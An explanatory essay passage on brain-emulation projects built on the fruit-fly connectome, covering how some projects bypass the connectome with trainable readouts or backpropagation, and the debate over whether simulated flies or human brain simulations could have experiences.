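Some projects add a second, trainable program to the connectome, and this program learns to turn the simulated neurons' activity into good moves. If it is flexible enough, it can learn to play well from many kinds of activity, so its success is weak evidence about the fly. Others use backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, to adjust the strengths of the simulated connections until the output is right. This replaces the strengths researchers estimated from a real fly with whatever works best in the game. Mineault says that in these projects the connectome is "beside the point", although he likes that they interest people in the science. He says that getting a working loop through an unaltered connectome still needs research.

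### What the builders say about experience

Andregg called Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal", according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026). He said that nobody knows what its experience is, but that the company takes the possibility seriously. Eon is more confident about human brains. Wright reports that the company thinks a perfect simulation of a person's brain would be conscious, because a replica that reproduced every firing would also have the person's memories and feelings.

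As Wright describes it, this is the pattern reading of the signal claim, which implies that a replay would produce the experience just as a simulation would. Eon could avoid this conclusion by requiring that the neurons also cause one another to fire, as they do in its model.

Neither version of the argument supports the claim that the current simulated fly has experiences. Nobody has shown that the model's spikes match those of a living fly, and Shiu and colleagues expect many of them not to. A functionalist might not require matching spikes, but would require the right computation. The model calculates how a taste leads to a movement of the proboscis, but it doesn't calculate hunger, arousal or learning, any of which might matter if a fly has experiences. Nobody knows whether living flies have experiences, so researchers have no known case to compare the model with.

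The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Wright that it is "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system, and his fellow neuroscientist Anil Seth, like Searle, compares such a simulation to a simulated rainstorm. Their objection would apply even to a perfect simulation, so better maps and more biological detail wouldn't answer it. The kind of computer might matter too. These fly models run on conventional processors, which, according to IIT, can't have a brain's experience.

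Friston also thinks a computer could never fully simulate the human connectome, because the connections are always changing. This is a good objection to treating a map as a copy of a person, since a map shows the brain at one moment. It is less convincing as an objection to all simulations, because a program can include rules for changing its synapses, although researchers would have to discover those rules.

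Mineault says virtual fly brains are not conscious, responding partly to a Reddit user who worried that people might be torturing the virtual fly. The *Doom* project's stimulation of dopamine neurons may sound worrying, but in Shiu and colleagues' model these neurons excite other cells in the same way as any other excitatory neuron. In a living fly, dopamine also changes how cells respond and how strongly synapses work afterwards. A developer could add a learning rule so that damage in the game made some actions less likely. The virtual fly would then avoid damage, but whether it would also feel anything is the same question people ask about a simulated human brain.
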